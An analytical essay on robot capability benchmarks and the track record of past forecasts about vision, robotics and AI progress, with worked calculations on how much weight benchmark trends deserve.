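The laundry test is clearer evidence, because Physical Intelligence had many recordings of a small two-armed robot folding clothes but none of a much larger and heavier pair of industrial arms doing it. π0.7 folded T-shirts with the large arms in 80% of attempts. Ten expert operators, who averaged 375 hours' experience with other robots but had never folded a shirt with these arms, succeeded in 80.6%. The model also gripped the cloth from straight above, whereas people using the small robot had tilted the gripper.

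So LeCun's statement was too strong by April, if "useful" includes folding laundry. Hurst could still be right that data alone won't be enough. π0.7's success rate was often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar ones or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot. A household robot that fails at one new chore in three would be frustrating to use. But earlier models mostly failed at these unfamiliar tasks, and later models can reduce the failure rate further.

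### What the success rates measure

Robot success rates range from 12% to over 99%, depending mostly on the conditions. Videos are even less reliable, because a company may be showing the one attempt in a hundred that worked, as Newman warns.

| Test | Setting | Success | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLBench, best method as of January 2026 | Simulation | 89.4% | 18 short tasks, 100 demonstrations of each |
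| BEHAVIOR-1K, best team in 2025 | Simulated homes | 12.4% | Long household chores, counting only complete successes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Simulated humanoid | 61% | Ten tasks, 100 attempts, a general language model |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5, November 2026 | Two car factories | 96% | One sorting job, number of attempts undisclosed |
| DYNA-1, a towel-folding robot | Real napkins | 99.4% | One kind of object, 24 hours without help |

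BEHAVIOR-1K, in the second row, is a simulation, as the full chapter of the 2026 AI Index makes clear. Stanford HAI's summary of the Index obscures this by saying that robots succeed in only 12% of "real household tasks" and contrasting this with the simulated RLBench. The tasks are real in the sense that researchers asked people which chores they would like robots to do. Since both tests are simulated, the large difference between their results can't come from the difference between software and the physical world.

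Much of the difference could come from task length. RLBench tasks are short, such as stacking a few items. If a household chore consisted of 19 such steps, and a robot completed each at RLBench's success rate of 89.4%, it would finish the whole chore about 12% of the time (0.894^19). Real chores are not chains of independent steps, but the example shows that a robot can be fairly good at every part of a job and still rarely finish it. The winning team on BEHAVIOR-1K scored only 26% even with partial credit for unfinished chores, so its robot was often failing early.

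On RLBench, success rose from about 48% in 2022 to 89.4% in 2025. Failures therefore fell from 52% to 10.6%, halving about every 1.3 years, or 16 months (3 × ln 2 / ln(52/10.6)). This rate may not hold in homes. If it did, and failures on each step of the 19-step chore halved every 16 months, the robot would finish the chore 36% of the time after one halving and 60% after two, which would take less than three years.

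The 16-month figure shows that methods for learning short, well-demonstrated tasks improved quickly, but there are good reasons not to use it to predict when robots will work in homes. RLBench provides 100 demonstrations of each task, while a home contains pans, duvets and children's toys that nobody has shown the robot how to handle. Researchers have also spent years tuning their methods to the same 18 tasks. Simulators reproduce contact between objects less accurately than anything else, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real robots. And a simulated robot starts each attempt with everything back in place, while a real one has to deal with anything it broke in the last attempt.

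*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra, which was not built as a robot model, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts with the simulated humanoid, the best result among the models tested. With so few attempts, the margin of error is about ten points either way. Even so, general training evidently provides some of the knowledge needed to control a robot, which is another reason to doubt that robots need 100,000 years of their own data.

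### Metal brackets at Mercedes-Benz

The 96% figure is for the newest model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026) announced for Google DeepMind in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. The trial took place on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The Chinese journalist 宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that a humanoid called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into sorted containers. One model kept track of the job and another moved the arms and hands.

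Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long each took or how fast the line was running. The number of attempts affects how precisely the success rate can be known. A robot that succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, or 96%, could have a true success rate as low as 80%. If it succeeded at the same rate over a thousand attempts, the uncertainty would shrink to little more than one percentage point either way.

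A factory would want far better than 96%. If the figure refers to single parts and the robot handled one a minute, it would make about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift. The head of Apptronik, which makes Apollo 2, said that the model needed only a few weeks of extra training and performed almost as well when it moved to the real line. That is encouraging for factories, which can spend a few weeks on training for each job, but it isn't evidence of how the robot would cope with a job it had not practised.

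The laboratory results are better evidence on the pace of progress. Google DeepMind tested the new model on more than 200 tasks and reported that its success rates were 30% to 100% higher, in relative terms, than an earlier model's, depending on the type of task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports, for example, that success rates rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging cup, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

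Companies pick flattering examples, and the starting scores depend on the set-up. The July model scored 32% on a dustpan task, yet the November comparison starts from zero, so the two tests must have used different robots, tools or baselines. But a stalled field would not produce improvements like these on so many tasks at once.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

Robots are already dependable at simple jobs in places designed for them, with people stepping in when something goes wrong. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse picking robots succeed more than 99% of the time, and perhaps 99.9%. Goldberg says that Ambi's machines drop a parcel a few times an hour. They have sorted more than 100 million parcels in 22 machine-years, or about 520 an hour per machine, so three drops an hour would mean a success rate of about 99.4%.

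Reliability falls as the objects get more varied. DYNA's robot folds napkins with 99.4% success, but Physical Intelligence reports 95% for T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder items such as jeans. Neo, a $20,000 home humanoid from the company 1X, still needs a remote operator for most tasks, according to Newsroom America. Hurst expects robots to take ten years to start doing useful work in homes.

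Self-driving cars took years to get from a good demonstration to dependable service, and home robots may well do the same. Going from 75% success to 99% means cutting failures 25-fold, or halving them 4.6 times. That would take about six years at the RLBench pace, or nine if failures halve every two years. Hurst's ten years is therefore consistent with progress that doesn't stall.

Some household jobs also need much less reliability than driving does. A badly folded shirt hurts nobody, and a robot that takes half an hour to do the laundry is still useful if its owner is out. Rivière and Denain think that a robot with better than 90% reliability at folding and cleaning could sell widely at around $20,000. Cooking needs much more reliability, because hot oil can start a house fire. The first useful home robots will probably do only a few chores in which mistakes are harmless, and the other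 chores will probably take much longer to automate.

### What would count as a stall

The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) proposes judging robots by whether they can deal with unfamiliar objects, whether they notice and correct their own mistakes, and how long they work before someone has to step in. These are better measures than races or videos. They can be turned into a rough test, though the thresholds are a matter of judgement.

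| Measure | Latest figure | Sign of a stall by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete household chores on BEHAVIOR-1K | 12.4% (2025) | Still below 20% |
| Real tasks without demonstrations | 60–80% (π0.7, 2026) | No higher, despite ten times as much varied data |
| Screwing in a light bulb with a five-fingered hand | 36% (July 2026) | Still below 50% |
| Working time between human interventions in homes | No public record | Flat for three years |

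The BEHAVIOR-1K threshold favours the sceptics. Even if failures there halved only once in four years, the success rate would reach 56% by late 2029. If strong teams had kept entering, a score below 20% would mean that something was badly wrong.

If the light-bulb row alone stayed flat, progress on humanlike hands would probably have stalled. Brooks would then have been right about humanoids, but robots with grippers would still be getting better at handling objects. Flat results in all four rows would be much stronger evidence of a general stall, unless funding had dried up first. Goldberg doubts that investors will wait long for general-purpose robots. If they stopped paying, progress could halt for years without anyone having found a limit to what robots can learn.

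If scores on RLBench stopped rising, that would be very weak evidence of a stall, because only 10.6 percentage points are left to gain. The absence of robots from homes in 2029 would also be weak evidence if laboratory robots were failing less often each year. The most informative measure would be how long robots work between human interventions, and companies that put robots in homes could start publishing it now. California required self-driving companies to report a similar measure years before they carried passengers.

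## How have past forecasts about vision and robots turned out?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly software would learn to recognise, write and prove things, and overestimated how quickly robots would learn to use their hands. Driving is the main exception, because some forecasts were far too early and others far too late.

To score a forecast, we need an event, a date and a record of what had happened by that date. The forecast was too slow if the event happened well before the date, and too fast if it hadn't happened by then. The dates in Hanson's survey and Shulman's estimate of 2083 are still decades away, but the dates of many shorter forecasts have already passed. It also helps to check which assumption failed, because some forecasters got the date right for the wrong reason.

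### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec, the roboticist behind Moravec's paradox, also tried to calculate when computers would be powerful enough to match the brain. In the early 1970s he worked on robot vision with a computer much too slow for it. Many AI researchers at the time thought existing computers were fast enough and only the theory was missing. His adviser, John McCarthy, joked that the field needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

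Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used the retina to convert nerve tissue into computing power, because robot programs already did a similar job:

1. The optic nerve carries about a million signals, each of which reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
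2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10⁷ × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.

He then extended the fall in computer prices and concluded that $1,000 machines with this much power would appear in the 2020s.

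The third step is the weakest, because it assumes that brain tissue everywhere does about as much computing as the retina. The volumes are also rough. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which makes the brain at least 30,000 times as large, but not necessarily 100,000 times. If computing power doubles every year, though, a threefold error moves the forecast date by only 19 months, and a hundredfold error moves it by less than seven years.

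Moravec also cited Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He rated the computer at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about that fraction of his brainpower to chess. This is weak evidence because nobody had measured the fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

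The hardware forecast still looks about right. High-end personal computers were reaching 1,000 MIPS in 2000. *From AGI to ASI* estimates a 1.5-fold yearly improvement over the past six decades. At that rate, a 100,000-fold gain takes about 28 years (ln 100,000 / ln 1.5), which gives 2028.

It was not his first forecast. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, lists the earlier ones:

| When he made it | Computing needed, operations a second | Expected arrival |
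|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | Not restated | In a supercomputer in about 20 years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | In a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | In a $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

The best supercomputers reached a trillion calculations a second by 1998, about when he had predicted in his second forecast. By then he had multiplied his estimate of the speed needed by 100. He predicted computer speeds well, but they were easier to predict than what people could do with the computers.

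In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (December 2000) expected small robot vacuum cleaners to come first, followed by cleaning robots with arms. He thought human-sized "universal robots" with 5,000 MIPS of computing power might be able to do almost any simple chore by 2010. The vacuum cleaners came, and Brooks says that a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. Universal robots still have not arrived. A lack of computing power can't have been the reason, because at the rate of growth Moravec assumed, a high-end personal computer would have passed 5,000 MIPS by about 2003.

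He was right that the computers of the 1970s were far too weak, as the effect of graphics chips on image recognition later confirmed. But he underestimated how much computing training would take. He imagined that factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer inside a robot, would learn skills and copy them into every robot. A computer 1,000 times as powerful as his estimate for the brain would need about 160 years to do the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4.

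### Ten-year predictions from 2015

*Discussion of concrete near-to-middle term trends in AI*, a LessWrong post from February 2015, predicted rapid progress in speech, language, vision and robotics over the next five to ten years. It started the online argument in which a mathematician compared human and machine mistakes on ImageNet. A sceptic replied to the post with four "anti-predictions". A third participant said they would be surprised if any of the four came true, and thought ten years was plenty of time for new technology to reach the market.

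| The sceptic's forecast | By February 2025 | Who was closer |
|---|---|---|
| No robot butlers or maids | None on sale that could work alone | The sceptic |
| No big commercial success from dramatic advances in vision science | Face recognition and AI models that answer questions about photographs | The optimist |
| Assistants still annoying and not very useful | True until about 2022, then false | The optimist |
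| Robots work only in controlled settings, with no robot construction workers | True of handling objects, false of driving | Mostly the sceptic |

The first forecast still held at the end of 2026, when the home humanoid Neo relied on remote operators for most tasks. A participant in the 2015 thread who built robots for a living said his company's robot could greet guests and take their names but could not climb stairs. He didn't know whether a true robot butler was ten years away. Eleven years later, Brooks says no laboratory has shown a robot that can get around just about any American home, with its steps and clutter.

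The second forecast is harder to score because the sceptic allowed for an exception. He wrote that vision could succeed commercially where companies avoided the hard part by controlling lighting, clutter and camera position. Mugshots fit that exception, and Waymo partly does, since he had already observed that driverless cars relied on laser scanners, satellite positioning and prepared maps. But neural networks cut the failure rate of face searches twentyfold in four years, and companies sell the resulting programs. Later models also accept any photograph a customer gives them, whatever the lighting. A commenter who returned to the thread years afterwards thought the vision forecast had aged badly and the others fairly well.

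The sceptic was right about assistants for most of the decade. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander dates human-level transcription of accented speech to 2022. He also judges that ChatGPT, which appeared late that year, could answer ordinary factual questions better than an expert with internet access. This evidence is about assistants in general, and the voice assistants people had on their phones in 2015 may have stayed annoying for longer.

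The optimist's own forecasts were also mixed. He expected the ImageNet error to fall to 3% by the 2015 contest because he thought the winners had been halving it every year. It had actually fallen by 29% and 43% in the two previous contests. His forecast was still close, since the 2015 winner got 3.6% and the error reached 3% a year later. He was much further off in claiming that vision was "quite nearly a solved problem" and that machines would overtake people on all vision tasks within a few years, as the results on ObjectNet and *Humanity's Sixth Sense* later showed.

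So the sceptic was mostly right about robots and wrong about software, while the optimist was the other way round. Both seem to have treated robots and software as one field that would either succeed or disappoint. The original post explicitly made a related assumption, that good vision software would be the foundation for "an explosion of smarter industrial and consumer robotics". That explosion did not follow, even though the vision software arrived. The post's forecast for driverless cars was better, since it expected them to come to fruition but warned that ten years might be too short for them to become common.

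Many of his other forecasts can't really fail. "Tremendous advances" in vision would describe almost any decade since 1990.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest with better-defined questions. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score any system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level. The other two benchmarks test vision. In Something Something v2, a program must recognise what is happening in short video clips. The last benchmark uses small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection that an attacker has altered slightly to fool the program.

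| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Manipulated images | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Both vision results fell within the range the forecasters considered 90% likely, but both text results fell outside it. Video recognition improved slightly faster than expected, and resistance to manipulated images was the only one of the four measures to fall short of the forecast. The combination worried Steinhardt because it suggested that AI systems were gaining capability faster than robustness.

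The mathematics forecast was far too low. Hypermind's forecasters expected a score of about 52% in 2025, and the best system almost reached it three years early. Steinhardt had also paid a group of experienced forecasters about $2,500 for a prediction about 2026, and they gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by then.

But the size of the error depended on a single day. The record stood at about 7% until 30 June 2022, the day the forecast fell due, when a paper reported 50.3%. If the paper had come out a day later, the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic. When records move in jumps, scoring a forecast on one date is a noisy way to judge it.

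A year later, *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared several groups' forecasts for the two text benchmarks. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus did best, about level with Steinhardt himself. AI experts in a separate tournament came next, followed by that tournament's superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. Hypermind's forecasters came last and again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. Steinhardt had previously thought that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. He suggested that the experts did better this time because they gave considered numbers for a small reward, whereas his earlier view relied on hallway conversations.

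He did not score the vision benchmarks that year, so the contest's evidence about vision comes from a single year and two forecasts that were slightly wrong in opposite directions. This gives very little support to the idea that people underestimate progress in recognition.

### Laundry, Lego and the Riemann hypothesis

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked 352 machine learning researchers in the spring of 2016 when AI would reach 32 milestones. About 25 to 50 people answered each question. These are the milestones that bear most directly on perception and robots:

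| Milestone | Median forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | Early 2022 | Not reached | Too fast |
| Build any Lego set from the instructions, with general-purpose robot hardware | Late 2024 | Not reached by 2023, and probably not since | Too fast |
| Recognise a new kind of object in real scenes after one labelled picture | Late 2025 | Not reached by 2023 | Unclear |
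| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a person | Early 2024 | 2022 | Slightly too slow |
| Show a filmed scene realistically from a very different angle | Early 2028 | 2021 | Too slow |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets | Early 2028 | Not yet due | Open |

The dates and judgements for 2021 to 2023 are Alexander's, and he calls the grading subjective. For laundry, Physical Intelligence's robots still fail with about a quarter of harder items such as jeans, too many to satisfy a clothing shop. The Lego verdict is an inference that a robot hand that usually fails to screw in a light bulb is unlikely to build any set in the catalogue.

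The forecast date of 2028 for running 5 km may prove too late, because a humanoid has already beaten the human record over 100 metres. This suggests that researchers overestimate progress in handling objects, but not in physical skills generally.

Small misses in these surveys mean little, because the wording of a question can move the answer by years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of 2,778 researchers conducted in autumn 2023. For each question about timing, half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw given chances, including 50%, and half gave the chances by given years. For machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 34.

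Alexander found another reason for doubt when he compared the 2016 survey with a 2022 one that repeated its questions. In his figures, the expected date for laundry moved from mid-2021 to 2027, so the experts thought it was about five years away both times. His figures for some milestones differ from the published medians by several years or more. He suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard but possible problem, whatever the current year is. If so, some of the 2016 survey's successes were luck.

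He also reports that nine milestones arrived earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none arrived later. This is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it appears, because he was writing about a year after the survey and most of the forecasts were for 2025 or later, so a milestone could already be early but could hardly be late. His stronger evidence is that some of the nine, including winning at poker, had already happened when the respondents predicted they were years away.

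Respondents to the 2023 survey expected robots to fold laundry within ten years and to do the electrical wiring of a new house in 17, or about 2040. They expected AI to take a decade longer, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. AI helped prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, 24 years earlier than they expected. That error is far too large to be explained by the wording of the question.

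The physical milestones are harder to score because the survey counts a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to try. A laboratory that spent a year on folding jeans might match a shop employee, which would make the 2016 forecast about five years too early rather than more, but nobody can check this until a laboratory tries.

### Brooks's scorecards

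Rodney Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year, meaning that something will not happen before then. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that they had held up well but that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. In July he reviewed them again and ruled on seven dated between 2026 and 2028 because he considered their outcomes already clear.

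| Prediction | No earlier than | State of things in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | No demonstration |
| Robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one |
| Robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
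| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo in five major cities in 2025, aiming for ten |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 | Not yet due |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points | 2032 | Disputed |

Brooks's forecasts about household robots and deliveries have been good, and he made them when companies were promising far more. He thinks he was still too hopeful, because he expected governments to fund research on robots for elderly care and they did not.

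The last row is a problem for Brooks because Waymo's passengers can already choose where to go within large parts of several major cities. A passenger who books a ride with nobody at the wheel would say the event had happened, and on that plain reading his date was about a decade too late. He keeps the prediction open because people in control centres still help the cars, which he says is not what companies meant in 2018 when they promised cars that drove themselves. That is a reasonable description of the technology, but it is a generous way to score the forecast, since he decided how to treat the human helpers only after the taxis had appeared.

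A "no earlier than" prediction also gets easier to satisfy the later its date. Someone who had written "not before 2050" beside every item would have an almost perfect record but would have told nobody anything useful. Such a list should be judged by how close its dates are to the real ones. For elderly care, Brooks now expects the real date to be "much, much further away" than 2028.

In his newest forecast about robots, he predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, although he thinks it may improve markedly before then. He doesn't specify how dexterous robots would have to be to prove him wrong, so he and the makers of humanoids could easily disagree in 2036 about who was right.

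### Recent forecasts about software

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected more progress than most people did, but he still predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, would be only 32% at the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.

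Some forecasts about software have predicted faster progress than occurred. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of extremely rapid progress. It predicted a score of 85% by the middle of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software bugs. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reported that the best score was 74.5%, barely above the forecast's starting point of 72%. A later check, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), found that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as in the story.

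This is consistent with Todd's results. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than almost any other forecast, so progress could be slower than it predicted and still much faster than superforecasters expected. But Todd's main examples are test scores and company revenue, which don't show whether people also underestimated robots.

### Where the errors fall

Sorting the scored forecasts by kind of task gives this:

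| Task | Too slow | About right | Too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising sights and sounds | No commercial success for vision (2015), showing a scene from a new angle and transcribing speech (2016) | ImageNet at 3% (2015), video recognition (2021) | Vision nearly solved (2015), manipulated images (2021) |
| Text, code and mathematics | Useless assistants (2015), MATH and MMLU (2021), a Millennium Prize problem (2023), FrontierMath | – | SWE-bench Verified (2025) |
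| Handling objects | – | No butlers (2015), Brooks on elderly care and parcels (2018) | Universal robots (2000), butlers by 2025 (2015), laundry and Lego (2016) |
| Driving | Brooks on taxis (2018) | Cars working but not yet common (2015) | Company promises |

The clearest result is that none of these dated forecasts proved too pessimistic about what robots could do with their hands, so the cell under handling objects is empty. Benjie Holson's remark about how hard it would be for a robot to open a lock with a key comes closest to an exception. It soon looked too pessimistic, but it gave no date.

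The evidence on text and mathematics is nearly as one-sided, and the errors there are much larger. The record on recognition is more mixed than the simple pattern implies. People expected the best systems to take longer than they did, but the two forecasts that proved too optimistic were both about vision that works on any image, including those taken from odd angles or altered to cause mistakes. Handling objects is difficult for the same reason, because a robot maid or a Lego builder has to cope with whatever is in front of it. The divide may therefore be partly between doing something well on a test and doing it dependably, and only partly between software and machines.

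The table is not a fair sample, because it contains only forecasts that one person wrote down and another checked, and several come from the same few people. However, filling the empty cell would take many missing cases, and the 24-year error on the Millennium Prize problems came from the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time.

The forecasts that expected capable robots too soon each also focused on one obstacle. Moravec thought a lack of computing power was holding robots back, and the 2015 post attributed the delay to computer vision. Both obstacles were real, but after computing power and vision improved enormously, robots turned out to need large amounts of movement data and better hands too. Anyone who now predicts capable household robots as soon as there is enough data is making the same kind of argument, and would need to show that nothing else is in the way.

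## How much weight should a benchmark trend carry in a timeline forecast?

A steady trend should get most of the weight in a forecast of the same benchmark two or three years ahead, and perhaps less than half in a forecast nine years ahead. It should hardly affect a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive unless someone can show how the score relates to the work that machines would have to do. The ImageNet contest is a good example because a forecaster at the end of 2011 had only two results, and we now know the later ones.

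### Two contests, six dates

The winning error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. Suppose the forecaster wants to know when it will reach 5.1%, which later became the usual human baseline. Nobody had yet measured how well people did on the contest, so even this target relies on hindsight.

The easiest method is to extend a straight line. The error fell from 28.2% to 25.8% in a year, a drop of 2.4 percentage points. At that rate, falling another 20.7 points to 5.1% would take 20.7/2.4 = 8.6 years, until about 2020. The forecaster could instead assume that the error falls by the same proportion every year. Reaching 5.1% would then take ln(25.8/5.1) / ln(28.2/25.8) = 18.2 years, until about 2029. Microsoft's network reached that level in early 2015, so the straight-line forecast was about five years too late and the constant-proportion forecast about fourteen.

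A third scale is the number of pictures per mistake. The forecaster also has to decide whose progress to measure, because the 2010 winner did not return in 2011, and Xerox, which won in 2011, had an error rate of 33.6% the year before.

| What stays constant each year | Date from the winners' results | Date from Xerox's own results |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points removed | 2020 | 2014 |
| Share of errors removed | 2029 | 2017 |
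| Extra pictures per mistake | 2059 | 2028 |

A straight line assumes that the last few points of error are as easy to remove as the first. That can't hold for long, since the winners' line reaches zero error in 2022 and then goes negative. Assuming that error falls by a constant percentage avoids this problem and is usually the more sensible default, but it did worse here. Xerox's straight line missed by only about a year, but that was luck, since the same line predicts a perfect score eight months after it reaches 5.1% error.

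None of the six calculations could account for a neural network that had not yet entered the contest, and the two scores gave no sign that progress would suddenly speed up. But the graphics chips, labelled photographs and basic network design all existed by 2011, so a well-informed forecaster could have given a sudden speed-up a real probability.

If we include the network's winning result in 2012, extending the average pace since 2010 gives a date of 2014 assuming linear progress, and 2016 assuming a constant percentage improvement each year. That one contest made the two forecasts six and thirteen years earlier, so a forecaster who updated them every autumn would have been badly wrong for only about a year.

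### Choosing a scale with more data

Any curve with two adjustable numbers fits two results perfectly, so in 2011 no test could have shown which scale was best. With a longer record, a forecaster can fit each curve to the earlier results and see which one predicts the later ones.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to each of four measures of language model capability and compared their predictions for the following six months. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, and the best description was a pair of straight lines, with the line for models that reason before answering two to three times as steep as the line for models that don't. On the fourth measure, which gives models five attempts at a coding problem without outside tools, a single straight line predicted best. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on the first three,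 so the test is good evidence of a speed-up but can't determine the growth rate. One of the candidate curves was a hyperbola, which goes to infinity on a particular date, so curves that give similar predictions for the next six months can give completely different ones for the next ten years.

One of the four measures is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the task length, in human time, at which a model fails half the time. It plots the results on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling covers the same distance.

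*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that some doublings of an AI's time horizon are harder than others. Tasks that take a person 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a model's ability rose steadily, its progress would therefore seem fast on the shorter tasks and then slow down.

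A forecaster can't predict a slowdown from the curve alone either. An S-shaped curve looks exponential until it starts to bend, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when one is fitted to only the early part, small changes in the data greatly change the predicted ceiling. Evidence of a coming slowdown has to come from other sources, such as budgets.

### Years or inputs?

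A yearly trend reflects how fast people added compute and improved their methods. For OpenAI's CLIP models, the halving time would rise from 1.7 years to 3.3 if budgets stopped growing, even if methods kept improving at the same rate. A forecaster who tracked spending could anticipate this slowdown, which extending the old trend would miss.

In 2011 such a calculation would have been of little use, because nobody had measured how error in the contest depended on compute, and the kind of program that gained most from extra compute had not entered. Forecasting from inputs requires knowing which method will use them, so it works best when a forecaster can expect the method to stay much the same.

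### Borrowing from other benchmarks

A forecaster with two data points should look for more elsewhere. For ImageNet error to fall from 25.8% to 5.1%, it has to halve 2.34 times. Errors in matching faces on visa photographs had halved every 1.3 years up to 2010, and at that pace ImageNet error would reach 5.1% in about 2014. Face matching had improved much more slowly in the 1990s, with errors halving every 7.3 years, which gives 2028. The faster rate gave almost exactly the right date, but nobody in 2011 had a good reason to prefer it, because matching faces in passport-style pictures is a much narrower problem than recognizing a thousand kinds of object.

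Averaging more benchmark trends adds limited information because they depend on the same chips, the same methods and often the same research teams. If the errors of n trends have a pairwise correlation of r, their average is as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent trends. With a correlation of 0.5, ten trends are as informative as about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are as informative as just under 2. A forecaster therefore learns more by adding one benchmark whose progress has different causes than by adding many similar ones.

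*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) suggests testing a trend whose causes nobody understands by asking whether it would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law probably would have, because it depends on thousands of engineers in competing firms and not on any one of them. The ImageNet record is less robust, since the 2012 contest would have shown little progress if the Toronto team had not entered.

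### How likely is a break?

Computer vision had one clear upward break across the whole field between 1993 and 2017, a rate of about 4% a year. That rate is very uncertain, because one event in 24 years is statistically compatible with anything from 0.1% to 23% a year. Language models also had an upward break when reasoning models arrived in 2024, so such breaks are at least not extremely rare.

Suppose a trend has a 5% chance each year of a lasting speed-up and a 5% chance of a lasting slowdown. It then has a 73% chance of surviving three years (0.9³), a 39% chance of surviving nine and a 15% chance of surviving eighteen. On these numbers, the straight-line forecast for 2020 was more likely to fail than to hold, and the forecast for 2029 was very unlikely to hold. Forecasters should therefore give a trend less weight for more distant dates, even if it has been perfectly smooth so far.

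Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 benchmark curves by shape, and their results are another source for the weights. About 43% rose fairly steadily, 35% levelled off, and 22% stayed flat and then jumped. These shapes describe whole curves in hindsight, so they are only a rough guide to what a trend will do next.

### From two dates to a distribution

Rounding those shares gives illustrative weights of 45% for the trend continuing, 35% for a slowdown and 20% for a speed-up. The forecaster still needs dates for each case:

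1. If the trend continues, the error reaches 5.1% at some point from 2020 to 2029, the range between the straight line and the constant percentage. Each year is equally likely.
2. If progress slows, it gets there between 2030 and 2059.
3. If progress speeds up, it gets there between 2012 and 2019.

The 20% chance of a speed-up is spread evenly over eight possible years, so each year gets 2.5%. Four of those years fall by the end of 2015, which makes the chance of success by then 10%. The median falls in 2026, when the 20% for a speed-up and two-thirds of the 45% for the trend (30%) add up to 50%.

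| Speed-up / trend / slowdown | Chance by end of 2015 | Median date | Chance after 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 45 / 35 | 10% | 2026 | 35% |
| 10 / 80 / 10 | 5% | End of 2024 | 10% |
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 25% | End of 2019 | 20% |
| 10 / 30 / 60 | 5% | End of 2034 | 60% |

The median varies by fifteen years depending on the weights, and no one in 2011 could have shown that any of these rows was unreasonable. All four forecasts were too slow, but each gave some probability to what happened, whereas "2020" and "2029" gave it none. A forecaster who had put 20% on a speed-up would also have known to look for signs of one.

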